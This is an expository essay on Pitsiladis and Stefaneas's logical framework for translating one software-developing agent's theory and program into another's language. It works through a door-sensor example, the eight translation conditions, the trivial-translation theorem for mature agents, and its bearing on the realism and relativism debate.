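# Translating one agent's beliefs and programs into another agent's language: what a translation must preserve

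## Two agents with a shared specification: worlds, truth, theories and programs

In logic, a translation maps each sentence of one language to a sentence of another while preserving some chosen feature of the sentences, such as their truth or which sentences follow from which others. In computer science, a compiler similarly translates source code from one language into another, and the two versions should behave alike. There is more than one reasonable standard for how much a map must preserve to count as a faithful translation.

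It is harder to say what a translation must preserve when the two agents disagree. Two engineers might work on the same task, using different programming languages and vocabularies, while one of them is wrong about how the equipment behaves. If a translation into the other engineer's language must preserve truth values, the mistaken theory remains false, but if it must preserve only relations of consequence, the theory might become true. Pitsiladis and Stefaneas (2022), in *A Logical Framework to Model Software Development by Multiple Agents*, chose the weaker requirement, in part because the stronger one would stop more mature agents from "correctly reinterpreting the false theories of their less mature counterparts". It is not obvious that such a reinterpretation is a translation rather than a change of subject. Settling this requires a setting in which truth can differ between agents and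 still depend on something outside them both.

### Where the framework comes from

That setting grew out of formal learning theory, which uses mathematical proof to study what an inquirer can find out from a growing stock of evidence. Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly give an early version in "Thoroughly Modern Meno", a chapter of *Inference, Explanation, and Other Frustrations*, edited by Earman (1992). They fix a list of predicates and consider all the possible worlds, each of which determines which things each predicate applies to. Socrates receives an endless series of particular facts from one of these worlds and looks for a definition, for example of virtue, that is true there. On their reading of Plato, knowledge requires that Socrates eventually announce a true definition in every world that has one, whatever the order of the evidence, and never announce a false one. Nobody can do this,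 because any evidence received so far in favour of a definition could also have come from a world where the definition is false. In this early model, what is true depends only on the world and not on what Socrates believes.

Many philosophers of science would object at that point. Kelly and Glymour (1990), in *Getting to the Truth Through Conceptual Revolutions*, describe a sceptical argument that had become more or less standard: scientific method is supposed to choose among theories on the basis of evidence, but in a conceptual revolution meaning, truth and even what counts as observable can depend on the theory one holds. One response is to build this dependence into the mathematics. Kelly and Glymour (1992), in *Inductive inference from theory laden data*, define a "relativistic system", which specifies how truth, syntax and observability may vary with an inquirer's conceptual scheme.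 They then prove necessary and sufficient conditions for the existence of a method that detects the semantic status of a given string over such a system. Relativity of truth does not by itself make inquiry hopeless, since some relativistic systems, though not all, allow a reliable method.

Kelly, Cory Juhl and Glymour used the same idea in "Reliability, Realism, and Relativism", where a possible world is "the component of truth that cannot be manipulated at will", a phrase that Pitsiladis and Stefaneas quote. In 2017 the philosopher Aristidis Arageorgis used their model to describe two scientists, or two research programmes, who share some background knowledge but differ in concepts, logic and evidence. He asked when one's theory can be translated into the other's. Pitsiladis and Stefaneas replaced the scientists with software developers, each of whom writes a program as well as holding a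 theory.

When the model is applied to software instead of science, its shared part is still a set of possible worlds, but it stands for something different. Arageorgis's scientists share background knowledge about the world, while Pitsiladis and Stefaneas's developers share a specification, a standard their programs have to meet. A scientist should revise a theory that disagrees with the world. A developer should normally revise the program rather than the specification when the two disagree. In practice, developers sometimes revise an unrealistic specification or accept a program that is merely fit for use, but Pitsiladis and Stefaneas set these cases aside.

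### Sentences, programs and what they mean

The following small example illustrates the definitions. A door has a sensor that reads 0 or 1. In the actual world, w, a reading of 1 means that the door is shut, but in another possible world, v, it means that the door is open. Two agents must each write a program that sounds an alarm when the door is open.

Everything an agent writes is a string over a fixed finite alphabet. H is the set of sentences, which are the strings an agent can put forward as hypotheses, and P is the set of programs. P may include code with typing errors, since programmers write such code. The empty string, e, belongs to both sets. We assume that H and P share no other string. The definitions do not guarantee this, but a translation will be a single function that acts on sentences and programs together, and it would be awkward if it had to treat one string in two ways.

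A truth assignment is a function u that gives each sentence in H one of the values true (t), false (f) or meaningless (?). The only constraint is that the empty string gets the value ?. H has no grammar, so "not-A" is a string like any other, and a truth assignment need not make it false when A is true. The door example will stipulate that negation works in the usual way.

Programs are neither true nor false, so they need a different kind of meaning. Pitsiladis and Stefaneas allow the meaning of a program p, written ‖p‖, to be any mathematical object, because one developer may work in a functional language and another in a procedural one. They require only a bottom value and a relation of simulation between meanings. The bottom value, ⊥, is the meaning of every program that makes no sense, including the empty program. A program q simulates p when q shows at least the behaviours of p. Simulation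 is a preorder, which means that every program simulates itself, and if r simulates q and q simulates p, then r simulates p. Two different programs may simulate each other, and they then count as equivalent in behaviour. Every program simulates a program whose meaning is ⊥.

In the door example, let the meaning of a program be the set of (reading, response) pairs that can occur when it runs. A program that sounds the alarm at 1 has the pairs (1, sound) and (0, silent), while one that sounds it at 0 has the pairs (0, sound) and (1, silent). Let q simulate p when q's set contains p's, and let ⊥ be the empty set. Neither alarm program simulates the other. A program that may either sound the alarm or stay silent at each reading simulates both, because simulation depends only on what a program can do, regardless of whether it should do it.

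### Worlds, specifications and agents

A possible world in this framework is a function that takes a program, a hypothesis, an action and a stage of time (n = 0, 1, 2, ...). It returns a semantics for programs (the meanings, the bottom value and the simulation relation), a truth assignment and a piece of evidence. The sets of possible actions and possible evidence can be chosen to suit the application. Pitsiladis and Stefaneas add that the definition is behavioural, meaning that it specifies how a world responds but not what it is made of.

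The function does not take the agent's identity as an input, so two agents who submit the same program, hypothesis and action at the same stage get the same response. If a sentence is true for one agent and meaningless for the other, the difference must come from something they did differently. In the door example, suppose each agent's action always includes a declaration of its vocabulary and programming language. The world then evaluates the sentences of that vocabulary and gives every other string the value ?. The framework thus allows a limited relativism, in which an agent can choose the terms in which the world responds but not what the response is.

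A specification K is a set of possible worlds, and a requirement corresponds to the set of worlds where it applies. One world in K might permit more programming languages than the others, and another might not require users to log out within five minutes of logging in. What all the worlds in K have in common is the specification in the ordinary sense of a list of requirements, so a larger K is a weaker specification. In the door example, K contains w and v. Both agents may assume that the sensor tracks the door and has two readings, but neither may assume which reading corresponds to which state of the door.

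A world's response depends on the stage n, so a specification can change over time. It changes in the same way for everyone who follows it, because the response does not depend on what any agent did earlier. Kelly, Juhl and Glymour's more general worlds could respond to an agent's whole history, and even to its future acts. Pitsiladis and Stefaneas gave up that generality so that specifications would not depend on any one programmer's actions.

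An agent is a function that maps each finite sequence of evidence to a program, a hypothesis and an action. Pitsiladis and Stefaneas call it a program generator, so that the term can cover a programmer, a team or an automatic code generator. Their example is a programmer who builds a web application with a login page and a control panel. The program is a string of PHP code. The hypothesis is a conjunction of formulas in temporal logic, for example that the application refuses any request for a control-panel page from anyone without the administrator role. The action is to save a version of the code and choose which tests to run, and the resulting evidence includes the test results.

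### One round of the exchange

The agent moves first, with no evidence at all. In symbols, for an agent δ in world w:

δ(no evidence) = (p₀, h₀, a₀)

w(p₀, h₀, a₀, 0) = (semantics, truth assignment, e₀)

δ(e₀) = (p₁, h₁, a₁)

Here p, h and a stand for program, hypothesis and action, and e₀ is the first piece of evidence. The exchange continues in the same way forever, and at each stage the agent can consult all the evidence so far.

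The more careful of the two agents at the door has two sentences in its vocabulary, B ("1 means shut") and not-B. At stage 0 it knows nothing about the wiring, so it guesses not-B and writes a program that sounds the alarm at 1. Its action is to hold the door open and read the sensor. World w responds with the meaning of the program, a truth assignment on which B is true and not-B is false, and the evidence "0". An open door reads 0, so 1 must mean shut. At stage 1 the agent changes its hypothesis to B and rewrites the program to sound the alarm at 0. If the world had been v, the evidence would have been "1", and the agent would have kept both its guess and its program.

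The agent receives only evidence as input. The world also returns a truth assignment, but the agent cannot read it, except for any part the application encodes in the evidence, as test results do. If the agent could read the truth assignment, inquiry would end after one round.

The other agent has a vocabulary consisting of A ("1 means open") and not-A. It guesses A, writes a program that sounds the alarm at 1, and reads the sensor without looking at the door. A reading alone fits both worlds, so the agent has no reason to change anything and still holds A at stage 1. From here on, we compare the two agents at stage 1 in world w.

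### Language, entailment and theory

The rest of the framework's logical vocabulary comes from the truth assignments. An agent's language in a given world at a given stage is the set of sentences that are true or false for that agent in that world at that stage. The less careful agent's language consists of A and not-A, and the careful agent's consists of B and not-B.

| | A ("1 means open") | not-A | B ("1 means shut") | not-B |
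|---|---|---|---|---|
| World w (actual) | false | true | true | false |
| World v | true | false | false | true |

The table shows both agents, but each pair of columns belongs to only one of them. The string B is meaningless to the agent that uses A, and vice versa.

A sentence r locally entails s in a world w when r is false in w or s is true in w. This relation is very weak. The sentence A is false in w, so in w it locally entails not-A and also any meaningless string. Entailment over the specification K is stronger, because r must locally entail s in every world of K. A does not entail not-A over K, since K contains the world v, where A is true and not-A is false.

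An agent's theory is the set of all sentences that its current hypothesis entails over K. In symbols, with h for the hypothesis:

T = {s in H : h entails s over K}

For the less careful agent, h is A. The only world in K where A is true is v, and the only sentence true for that agent in v is A, so its theory is {A}. For the careful agent, h is B, which is true only in w, and the same reasoning gives the theory {B}. In w, the actual world, A is false and B is true.

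If the specification K contained only w, A would be true in none of its worlds and would therefore entail everything over K. The theory of an agent that holds A would then be the whole of H, including meaningless strings as well as false sentences. Because K also contains v, the mistaken agent has a definite theory. Its error is coherent, since everything it believes is true in v, a world that both agents initially allowed.

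### Valid, correct, complete, mature

A program is valid when it has a meaning other than ⊥ in every world of K. A valid program makes sense but may not do its job. Both alarm programs at the door are valid, although in w the program that sounds at 1 goes off whenever the door is shut. A looser notion applies to a single world. The programs that make sense to an agent in that world are those with a meaning other than ⊥ there, the empty program, and whatever program the agent has just produced, even if that program is gibberish.

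Pitsiladis and Stefaneas then define four properties that an agent can have in a world w of K at a given stage:

- The agent is valid if its current program is valid.
- It is correct if its current hypothesis is true in w.
- It is complete if its theory contains every sentence that is true for it in w.
- It is mature if it is valid, correct and complete.

Neither correctness nor completeness is much use alone. The careful agent could have a third sentence C, "the sensor has two readings", which is true in both worlds. If it adopted C as its hypothesis, it would be correct, but C does not entail B over K, so its theory would lack a truth that the agent can state. Completeness without correctness is even easier to achieve, since an agent that offers the empty string as its hypothesis is complete. The empty string is never true and so entails everything.

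Together the two conditions pin the theory down. If an agent is mature in w, its theory is exactly the set of sentences that are true for it in w. The proof takes two lines:

1. Let s be in the theory. Then h entails s in every world of K, and so in w; h is true in w by correctness, so s is true in w.
2. Let s be true in w. Then s is in the theory, by completeness.

The argument does not depend on the program's validity. Line 1 requires only correctness, so any correct agent's theory contains only truths, though it may not contain all of them.

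At stage 1 in world w, the careful agent is mature because its program makes sense in both worlds, B is true in w, and B is the only truth it can express there. The other agent is valid but less mature, because it is neither correct nor complete. A is false in w, and the agent's theory lacks not-A, the one truth it can express there.

Maturity is a property of an agent in a world at a stage, and an agent can be mature without using a good method. The agent that never looked at the door would have been mature by luck had the world been v. A mature agent also need not know that it is mature. Glymour and Kelly's Socrates has a much harder task, since he must succeed in every world and recognise when he has succeeded. The definition comes closer to reliability if it requires an agent to be mature in every world of K from some stage onwards, and Pitsiladis and Stefaneas finally use it in this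 form. The careful agent meets this standard as long as it keeps to what its test showed, because the same test would have led it to the truth in v.

In another respect, maturity is demanding, because a mature agent's hypothesis is a single sentence that must entail everything the agent can truly say. If a sentence true in w is false in another world of K, the hypothesis must be false in that world too, or it would not entail that sentence over K. This is easy with two sentences about a door, but it may be impossible in a rich language, where there may be no single sentence strong enough.

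The definition also doesn't ensure that an agent's program is correct. Pitsiladis and Stefaneas use the world's response to the hypothesis to determine whether a program meets its specification. That works when the hypothesis describes the program, as it does in their web developer example, but in the door example A and B describe only the sensor. An agent that held B and still ran the program that sounds the alarm at 1 would count as mature under the definition, even though its alarm would go off at the wrong times. To close this gap, one would have to add sentences about the alarm to the agent's language, and completeness would then require the agent to get those right as well.

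The definitions so far do not relate one agent's strings to the other's. Entailment holds between sentences of one agent, and simulation between programs of one agent. An observer who could read both vocabularies would probably match A with not-B, since the two are true in the same world and false in the same world. A map that sent A to B instead would take the mistaken agent's theory to the mature agent's true one. Whether that map counts as a translation depends on the conditions a translation has to meet.

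## The eight conditions on a translation

Pitsiladis and Stefaneas define translation between the output of one agent, γ, and that of another, δ, when the two share a specification K. They compare only sentences and programs, leaving out actions and evidence because these concern only the exchange between each agent and its world. γ's output comes from a world w₁ at a stage m, and δ's from a world w₂ at a stage n. Both the worlds and the stages may differ.

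A translation is a function f. Its inputs are the sentences of γ's language in w₁ and the programs that make sense to γ there, and its outputs are strings in H or P. γ's output is translatable to δ's when at least one such function meets all eight conditions below. The notation leaves out worlds and stages, which the original attaches to every symbol:

- L(γ) is γ's language, and T(γ) is its theory.
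- P(γ) is the set of programs that make sense to γ in its world.
- V(γ) is the set of programs that are valid for γ, and p(γ) is its current program.
- r ⊨ s means that r locally entails s, and p ≼ q means that q simulates p.

The table keeps the original numbers but puts condition 4 last, with the conditions it resembles.

| No. | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | f(e) = e | The empty string goes to itself. |
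| 2 | f(L(γ)) ⊆ L(δ) | Sentences of γ's language go to sentences of δ's. |
| 3 | f(P(γ)) ⊆ P(δ) | Programs that make sense to γ go to programs that make sense to δ. |
| 5 | if r ⊨ s for γ in w₁, then f(r) ⊨ f(s) for δ in w₂ | Local entailment between sentences carries over. |
| 6 | if p ≼ q for γ in w₁, then f(p) ≼ f(q) for δ in w₂ | Simulation between programs carries over. |
| 7 | f(T(γ)) ⊆ T(δ) | γ's theory lands inside δ's theory. |
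| 8 | f(V(γ)) ⊆ V(δ) | Valid programs go to valid programs. |
| 4 | f(p(γ)) ≼ p(δ) | δ's current program simulates the translation of γ's. |

These conditions come from the 2022 text, which contains two slips that could mislead a reader. Condition 6 refers to δ's programs where it must mean γ's, and the reason for condition 4 is numbered 3. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Pitsiladis and Stefaneas call the work "a first step" towards examining translatability.

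### Keeping kinds apart

In the door example, let γ be the less careful agent, which uses A ("1 means open"), and let δ be the careful one, which uses B ("1 means shut"). γ's programming language has three working programs: x₀ sounds the alarm at 0 and stays silent at 1, x₁ does the reverse, and x\* may do either at each reading. δ's language has y₀, y₁ and y\*, which behave like x₀, x₁ and x\* respectively. All six programs are valid. x\* simulates x₀ and x₁, and y\* simulates y₀ and y₁. From stage 1 onwards, δ holds B and runs y₀.

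Suppose γ opens the door and checks the sensor. By stage 2 it has changed its hypothesis to not-A and its program to x₀, so the two agents differ only in their words. The obvious dictionary maps not-A to B, A to not-B, each x to the y that behaves the same way, and the empty string to itself. This dictionary meets all eight conditions, and small changes to it show why the first three are included.

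Condition 2 stops a translator from leaving a sentence untranslated. If we change the dictionary so that it sends A to A, a string that means nothing to δ, the other seven conditions still hold. Condition 5 still holds because local entailment only separates true sentences from all others, so it does not distinguish a meaningless string from a false sentence.

Condition 3 does the same for programs, but it matters less often because condition 8 already covers the valid programs and condition 1 covers the empty one. That leaves programs that make sense in w₁ but not in every world of K, and a current program that is gibberish. Suppose γ's language also has a siren program, which sounds at both readings and runs in w but not in v. Without condition 3, f could send the siren program to a string of gibberish in δ's language. Even with condition 3, f may send it to the empty program, because P(δ)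 contains the empty program. f can't send a sentence to the empty string, because the empty string is always meaningless and so no agent's language contains it.

Condition 1 has to be stated, even though it looks obvious, because the other seven do not imply it. Suppose f sends every program of γ's, and also the empty string, to y₀. The other seven conditions still hold, but f translates a blank file into a working alarm.

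### Preserving relations

Condition 6 requires a translation of programs to preserve simulation. Each agent has a simulation relation between its own programs, and if q simulates p by γ's standard, then f(q) must simulate f(p) by δ's. Pitsiladis and Stefaneas cannot require p and f(p) to have the same meaning, because the two agents' programs may have different kinds of meaning. The meaning of γ's program might be a function from readings to responses, while the meaning of δ's might be a series of changes to a machine's memory, and these are never equal, however well the programs match.

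If we drop condition 6, the obvious dictionary could send x\* to y₁ and leave everything else unchanged. x\* can do whatever x₀ can, but y₁ does the opposite of y₀ at each reading, so the translation would lose the fact that x\* covers the behaviour of x₀.

Truth values, by contrast, are the same three for every agent, but for sentences too the definition preserves only a relation, entailment. Condition 5 makes a difference to the case in which the two agents disagree. Go back to stage 1, when γ still holds A and runs x₁, and take both outputs from the actual world w. Consider a map that reverses the obvious dictionary:

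- A goes to B, and not-A goes to not-B.
- x₁ goes to y₀, x₀ goes to y₁, and x\* goes to y\*.
- The empty string goes to itself.

This reversed dictionary would turn γ's false theory into δ's true one, and γ's faulty alarm into δ's working one. It meets every condition except the fifth. In w, the false sentence A locally entails not-A. The dictionary translates these as B and not-B, but B does not locally entail not-B, because B is true and not-B is false.

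Sending not-A to B as well repairs the map. Both sentences then have a true translation, so every entailment carries over, and the repaired map meets all eight conditions. A false theory can therefore become true in translation, but in this example its denial also becomes true, because both are translated as B. No other translation of γ's two sentences meets the conditions. Condition 7 requires A to go to B, since B is the only sentence in δ's theory, and condition 5 then requires not-A to go to a truth, and B is the only truth in δ.

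The reversed dictionary fails only because both outputs come from w. If γ's output came from v, where A is true, the same dictionary would meet all eight conditions. It would then match γ's output in a world where γ is right with δ's output in a world where δ is right.

### Preserving commitments

The remaining three conditions concern an agent's commitments: its theory, the programs it could validly submit and the program it is running now. Condition 7 requires every sentence of γ's theory to have a translation in δ's theory. Condition 5 does not guarantee this on its own, because it concerns entailment in a single world, while a theory contains what the hypothesis entails over the whole of K.

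When the agents disagree, the obvious dictionary fails condition 7. It matches A with not-B, as an observer naturally would, but at stage 1 A is in γ's theory and not-B is not in δ's. If we keep its sentences but use the program part of the reversed dictionary, only condition 7 fails. An accurate matching of sentences is therefore not enough, because δ must also accept the translation of everything γ holds. In ordinary usage, we can translate an opinion into the language of someone who rejects it, but a translation in the sense of Pitsiladis and Stefaneas is closer to one agent's absorbing the other's theory.

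Condition 4 similarly requires δ's program to be able to do at least what the translation of γ's program does. The comparison has to use f's translation of γ's program, because γ's simulation relation may differ from δ's. At stage 1 the obvious dictionary sends x₁, the program γ is running, to y₁, which behaves identically. But δ is running y₀, which does not simulate y₁, so condition 4 fails. If both of γ's sentences go to B, as in the repaired map, condition 4 is the only one that fails.

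Conditions 4 and 7 both require δ's current output to cover γ's, and both allow it to go further. Under condition 4, δ's program must simulate the translation of γ's program. Under condition 7, δ's hypothesis must entail the translation of γ's hypothesis over K, because γ's hypothesis entails itself and so belongs to γ's theory.

Without condition 8, a translation f could satisfy all the conditions on programs by sending every one of γ's programs to the empty string. Conditions 4 and 6 hold because every program simulates the empty program, and conditions 1 and 3 also allow this map. It fails condition 8 because the empty program is not valid.

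Condition 7 has a gap. The function f is defined only for sentences in γ's language, but as Pitsiladis and Stefaneas point out, a theory may contain strings outside the language. Suppose a sentence D is true for γ in v and meaningless in w. A is true only in v, so A entails D over K, and D belongs to the theory of an agent that holds A. In w, however, D is not in that agent's language, so f(D) is undefined. The natural remedy is to apply condition 7 only to the part of γ's theory that lies in γ's language. The gap never matters for a correct agent, whose theory contains only truths, but it can matter for a mistaken one.

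### Chains and round trips

Translations compose. Suppose that f translates the output of an agent β into γ's, and g translates γ's output, from the same world and stage, into δ's. Then applying f and afterwards g translates β's output into δ's. Conditions 2 and 3 are what make this possible at all, because they ensure that f's outputs are strings on which g has a value. Most of the remaining conditions follow by applying each one twice. If f sends valid programs to valid programs and g does too, for example, so does the combination. Only condition 4 takes a longer argument:

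1. By condition 4 for f, f(p(β)) ≼ p(γ).
2. By condition 6 for g, g(f(p(β))) ≼ g(p(γ)).
3. By condition 4 for g, g(p(γ)) ≼ p(δ).
4. Simulation is transitive, so g(f(p(β))) ≼ p(δ).

Step 2 applies g to γ's current program even if that program is gibberish, so there is reason to count whatever an agent has just produced among the programs that make sense to it. The function that sends every string to itself is also a translation, from an agent's output to itself. Pitsiladis and Stefaneas conclude that the translations for a given specification form a category, which is a collection of objects linked by maps that compose in this way.

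Composition also settles what survives a round trip. If f translates γ's output into δ's and g translates δ's output back, then f followed by g is a translation of γ's output into itself. Conditions 4 and 7 then give:

g(f(p(γ))) ≼ p(γ)

g(f(T(γ))) ⊆ T(γ)

The program that comes back can do only what the original could do, and the theory that comes back contains only sentences γ already held. Both guarantees allow the result to be smaller than the original, so much can be lost. Suppose both agents also have the sentence C ("the sensor has two readings"), which is true in both worlds. At stage 2, γ's theory is {not-A, C} and δ's is {B, C}. One permissible f sends both not-A and C to C, and one permissible g sends both B and C to C. Each also sends the one false sentence of the language it translates from to a false sentence. γ's theory then returns as {C}, which is still true but omits γ's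 discovery about the wiring.

Programs can shrink in the same way. If γ were running x\*, f would have to send x\* to y₀, the only valid program that y₀ simulates, and g could then send y₀ to x₀. γ would send out an alarm that might do anything and get back one that sounds only when the door is open. This round trip happens to improve the program, but none of the conditions makes improvement more likely.

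The conditions protect sentences outside the theory even less. At stage 1, without C, they allow exactly one translation of δ's sentences back into γ's. Condition 7 sends B to A, the only member of γ's theory. Condition 5 then sends not-B to A as well, because not-B entails B and A is γ's only untrue sentence that entails A. So not-A translates to B, which translates back to A, the negation of the original sentence. Translating back also takes δ's true theory to γ's false one, so at the door the conditions let translation make a true theory false as well as a false theory true.

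### What the conditions leave free

None of the conditions requires its converse. f(r) may entail f(s) even when r does not entail s, which a conservative translation would forbid, and f(q) may simulate f(p) even when q does not simulate p. A sentence that γ rejects may translate to one in δ's theory, as not-A did at stage 1, and an invalid program may translate to a valid one. δ's theory may also contain any number of sentences that are not translations of anything γ holds.

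The translation f also does not have to respect "and", "or" or "not". The framework could hardly require this, since its sentences are strings without grammar. A translation may send a sentence and its negation to the same sentence, and it may send a conjunction to a sentence with no visible connection to the translations of its parts. It need not be one-to-one or reach every sentence or program that δ has.

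The definition also requires only that a suitable function exist. Neither agent has to know it or be able to compute it, and there may be many such functions for the same pair of outputs. Each function applies only to a particular pair of worlds and a particular pair of stages, so the agents could need a new one whenever either of them changes its mind. A may translate as B at stage 1 and as not-B at stage 2, even though A has the same truth value in w at both stages, whereas someone learning a foreign language expects a word to keep its meaning from one day to the next.

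## Why two mature agents can always be translated, and why this says little

At stage 2 both agents at the door are mature, and the obvious dictionary translates γ's output into δ's because their vocabularies happen to match. Pitsiladis and Stefaneas prove that a translation between mature agents exists even when their vocabularies don't match. Suppose γ is mature in a world w₁ of K at stage m, and δ is mature in a world w₂ of K at stage n. Then γ's output is translatable to δ's, or δ's output is translatable to γ's. The proof constructs the translation, first for sentences and then for programs.

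### The sentences

A mature agent's hypothesis is true, so each agent has at least one true sentence in its language. Assume that δ's language also contains a false sentence. Choose any true sentence of δ's, s₁, and any false one, s₀, and define:

f(s) = s₁ if s is true for γ in w₁

f(s) = s₀ if s is false for γ in w₁

Three of the eight conditions concern sentences, and this map meets them all:

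- Condition 2 holds because s₁ and s₀ both belong to δ's language.
- Condition 5 holds because local entailment depends only on truth values, and f leaves every truth value as it was.
- Condition 7 holds because γ is correct, so its theory contains only truths, which all go to s₁. δ is complete, so its theory contains s₁.

If neither language contains a false sentence, f sends every sentence to s₁ and the same reasoning applies.

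### The programs

For programs the rule is:

f(p) = p(δ), δ's current program, if p simulates at least one valid program of γ's

f(p) = e, the empty program, otherwise

Sending γ's valid programs to p(δ) and all the others to e would be simpler, but it would break condition 6. Suppose γ has a program that behaves just like x₀ in w and has no meaning in v. This program is not valid, but it simulates x₀ in w, so its translation must simulate the translation of x₀. The simpler rule would translate x₀ to p(δ), a working alarm, and the other program to e, a blank file, which does not simulate the alarm. The rule in the proof sends both programs to p(δ).

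Conditions 3, 4 and 8 hold because both outputs make sense to δ, p(δ) simulates both of them, and valid programs go to valid programs. This last fact follows because a valid program simulates itself, so it goes to p(δ), which is valid because δ is mature. For condition 6, suppose q simulates p. If p goes to the empty program e, the condition holds because every program simulates e. If p goes to p(δ), then p simulates some valid program. By transitivity, q simulates that program too, so q also goes to p(δ).

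Pitsiladis and Stefaneas say the remaining condition, condition 1, holds by definition, but this isn't quite right. The rule sends the empty program e to itself only if e simulates none of γ's valid programs, and the definitions allow it to simulate some. Suppose simulation compares only visible behaviour, and one of γ's valid programs runs without ever doing anything visible. The empty program then simulates it, so the rule translates the empty program as p(δ). This problem can't arise in the door example, where ⊥ is the empty set and a valid program's set of behaviours is never empty.

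### Why the theorem promises only one direction

The map for sentences preserves truth values, so it must send each of γ's false sentences to a false sentence of δ's. Suppose δ's whole vocabulary is C ("the sensor has two readings"), which is true in both worlds. If δ holds C and runs y₀, it is mature. At stage 2 γ holds not-A, but δ has no false sentence to which the map can send A. In the opposite direction, the map can send C to not-A. The proof therefore translates into whichever language has a false sentence, which is why the theorem is stated with an "or" between the two directions.

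The definition of translation is more permissive than the proof, however, because it does not require a false sentence to stay false. A translation can map both of γ's sentences to C. C entails itself and belongs to δ's theory, so conditions 2, 5 and 7 hold. Any mature agent has a true sentence that can be used in the same way, so sentences alone never prevent translation between mature agents.

Idle programs can prevent translation. Suppose γ has a valid idle program, one that the blank file simulates, and δ has none. Conditions 1 and 6 require the idle program's translation to be something a blank file simulates, and condition 8 requires it to be valid. δ has no such program, so γ's output can't be translated into δ's. From δ to γ, the proof's rule for programs works unchanged, and all of δ's sentences can be sent to one truth of γ's. If both agents have idle programs, f can send e to itself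 and every other program to an idle one.

So the theorem is true despite the gap in its proof. Its "or" is needed because of idle programs, not false sentences. If the empty program never simulates a valid one, any two mature agents are translatable in both directions.

### Agents that become mature and stay mature

The theorem compares two agents at fixed stages. Pitsiladis and Stefaneas also derive a version in the limit. If in every world of K each agent eventually becomes mature and stays so, then every world has a stage after which one agent's output is always translatable to the other's. This stage is the later of the two at which the agents become permanently mature. In the door example, it is stage 2.

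The corollary gives no bound on how long this takes. It applies the theorem separately at each stage, so even the direction of translation may change from one stage to the next.

### What the translation erases

Pitsiladis and Stefaneas call their translation trivial because it has only four output values: s₁, s₀, p(δ) and e. It preserves only whether a sentence was true and whether a program could do at least as much as some valid program.

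In the door example, suppose both agents have C in their vocabularies at stage 2, and we choose B as s₁ and not-B as s₀. Then γ's discovery about the wiring, not-A, translates to B, and so does C, the platitude that the sensor has two readings. A entails C over K, because C is true in every world, but their translations, not-B and B, contradict each other. If we choose C as s₁, the translation preserves that entailment but turns the discovery into the platitude.

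The programs x₀, x₁ and x\* all become y₀, so an alarm that sounds when the door is open, one that sounds when it is shut and one that might do anything have the same translation. The siren program, which runs in w and sounds at both readings, simulates none of these three, so it becomes a blank file.

Some natural ways of tightening the definition would not exclude this map. It already preserves every truth value, a demand that Pitsiladis and Stefaneas considered and declined to make. Because it changes no truth values, it is also conservative for local entailment. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026), which considers how to compare the practices of different mathematical communities, requires a sufficiently faithful translation to preserve and reflect consequence. Whether this excludes the trivial map depends on the consequence relation we choose. The map fails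 to reflect entailment over the specification, because C does not entail not-A over K, yet the two have the same translation.

The trivial map is also useless for communication, because a translator must find out whether one of γ's sentences is true before translating it. With an ordinary dictionary, δ could translate γ's report about the wiring and then go to the door and check it. If δ had to check the report first, it would learn nothing from the translation.

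Mature agents can have translations much better than the trivial ones, such as the obvious dictionary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee anything like it. The abstract of a talk on the same framework, *A Relativistic Formal Description of Software Development*, accordingly describes the result as a "(maybe trivial) translation". Pitsiladis and Stefaneas think that guaranteeing something better would require more information about the inner structure of programs and theories, which only more specific versions of the framework could supply. Emil Jeřábek's theorem about logics and Joachim Parrow's theorem about programming languages show that weak definitions make translations easy to obtain elsewhere too.

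### The argument from untranslatable theories

The theorem descends from one that Arageorgis proved for a philosophical purpose. Relativists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines them, hold that at least some things have their properties only relative to a framework of assessment. They typically add that no standpoint outside every framework could settle how such things really are. One argument for a sweeping relativism starts from the claim that two theories can be equally correct even though neither can be translated into the other. Its proponents reason that if both theories described the same world, a translation should exist, and they conclude that there is no single world that both describe.

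The opposing view, which Hilary Putnam called metaphysical realism, is that the world is a fixed totality of objects that do not depend on our minds. Rejecting it does not obviously make someone a relativist. *Between Realism and Relativism* (Parisien, 1989) examines Putnam's attempt to find a middle position, on which truth is idealised rational acceptability, and the worry that this position is itself an undesirable relativism.

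Arageorgis replied to the relativist in "Relativism, translation, and the metaphysics of realism" (2017). According to Pitsiladis and Stefaneas, his theorem assumes that the scientists share background knowledge and that each works in a way that leads asymptotically towards their own truth about the world. A translation between their theories then exists asymptotically, and it too is trivial. The theorem holds even if, as the relativist claims, truth, meaning, logic and evidence all depend on a scientist's choices.

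A relativist could reject the condition about background knowledge by arguing that people with radically different concepts share none. The model also puts both inquirers in possible worlds of the same kind, so it assumes a world that constrains them both. That assumption is fair in a reply to the relativist, which only has to show that the relativist's conclusion doesn't follow, but it means the theorem can't serve as an independent proof of realism.

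A more serious problem is that the translation is trivial. Two theories can be translatable even when they describe different worlds. For example, the reversed dictionary matched A in v with B in w, although the two sentences describe opposite wirings. Two theories can also be translatable when one is false, as the repaired map at stage 1 showed. If translatability is this easy, a relativist can grant that all equally correct theories have it and reply that the argument was instead about translation that preserves each sentence's meaning.

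One way to express that stronger idea is to require a sentence and its translation to have the same truth value in every world of K. The obvious dictionary meets this requirement, but the theorem no longer holds under it. Take the agent whose only sentence is C and the agent whose only sentences are A and not-A. Both are mature in w. C is true in both worlds, while A and not-A are each true in only one, so no sentence of either agent has a counterpart in the other's language.

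This example does not help the relativist much, though. Both agents are standing at the same door, and the only obstacle to translation is that they talk about different features of it. A realist can accept that correct theories are sometimes untranslatable but deny that this shows they describe different worlds. I think this is a better reply than the trivial translation. The relativist would need two theories that compete over the same subject and still have no translation, and it is hard to establish that no translation exists. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* makes the related point that failing to construct a translation does not show that two practices are inequivalent.

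### Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes

In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Donald Davidson tried to show that conceptual relativism does not make sense. He describes it as the view that two conceptual schemes may not be translatable into each other, and that what counts as real in one may not count as real in the other. Aune (1987), in *Conceptual Relativism*, summarises Davidson's alternative as the view that people may have different languages and describe the world differently, but their languages can be translated into each other and the truth of their assertions depends on a common world.

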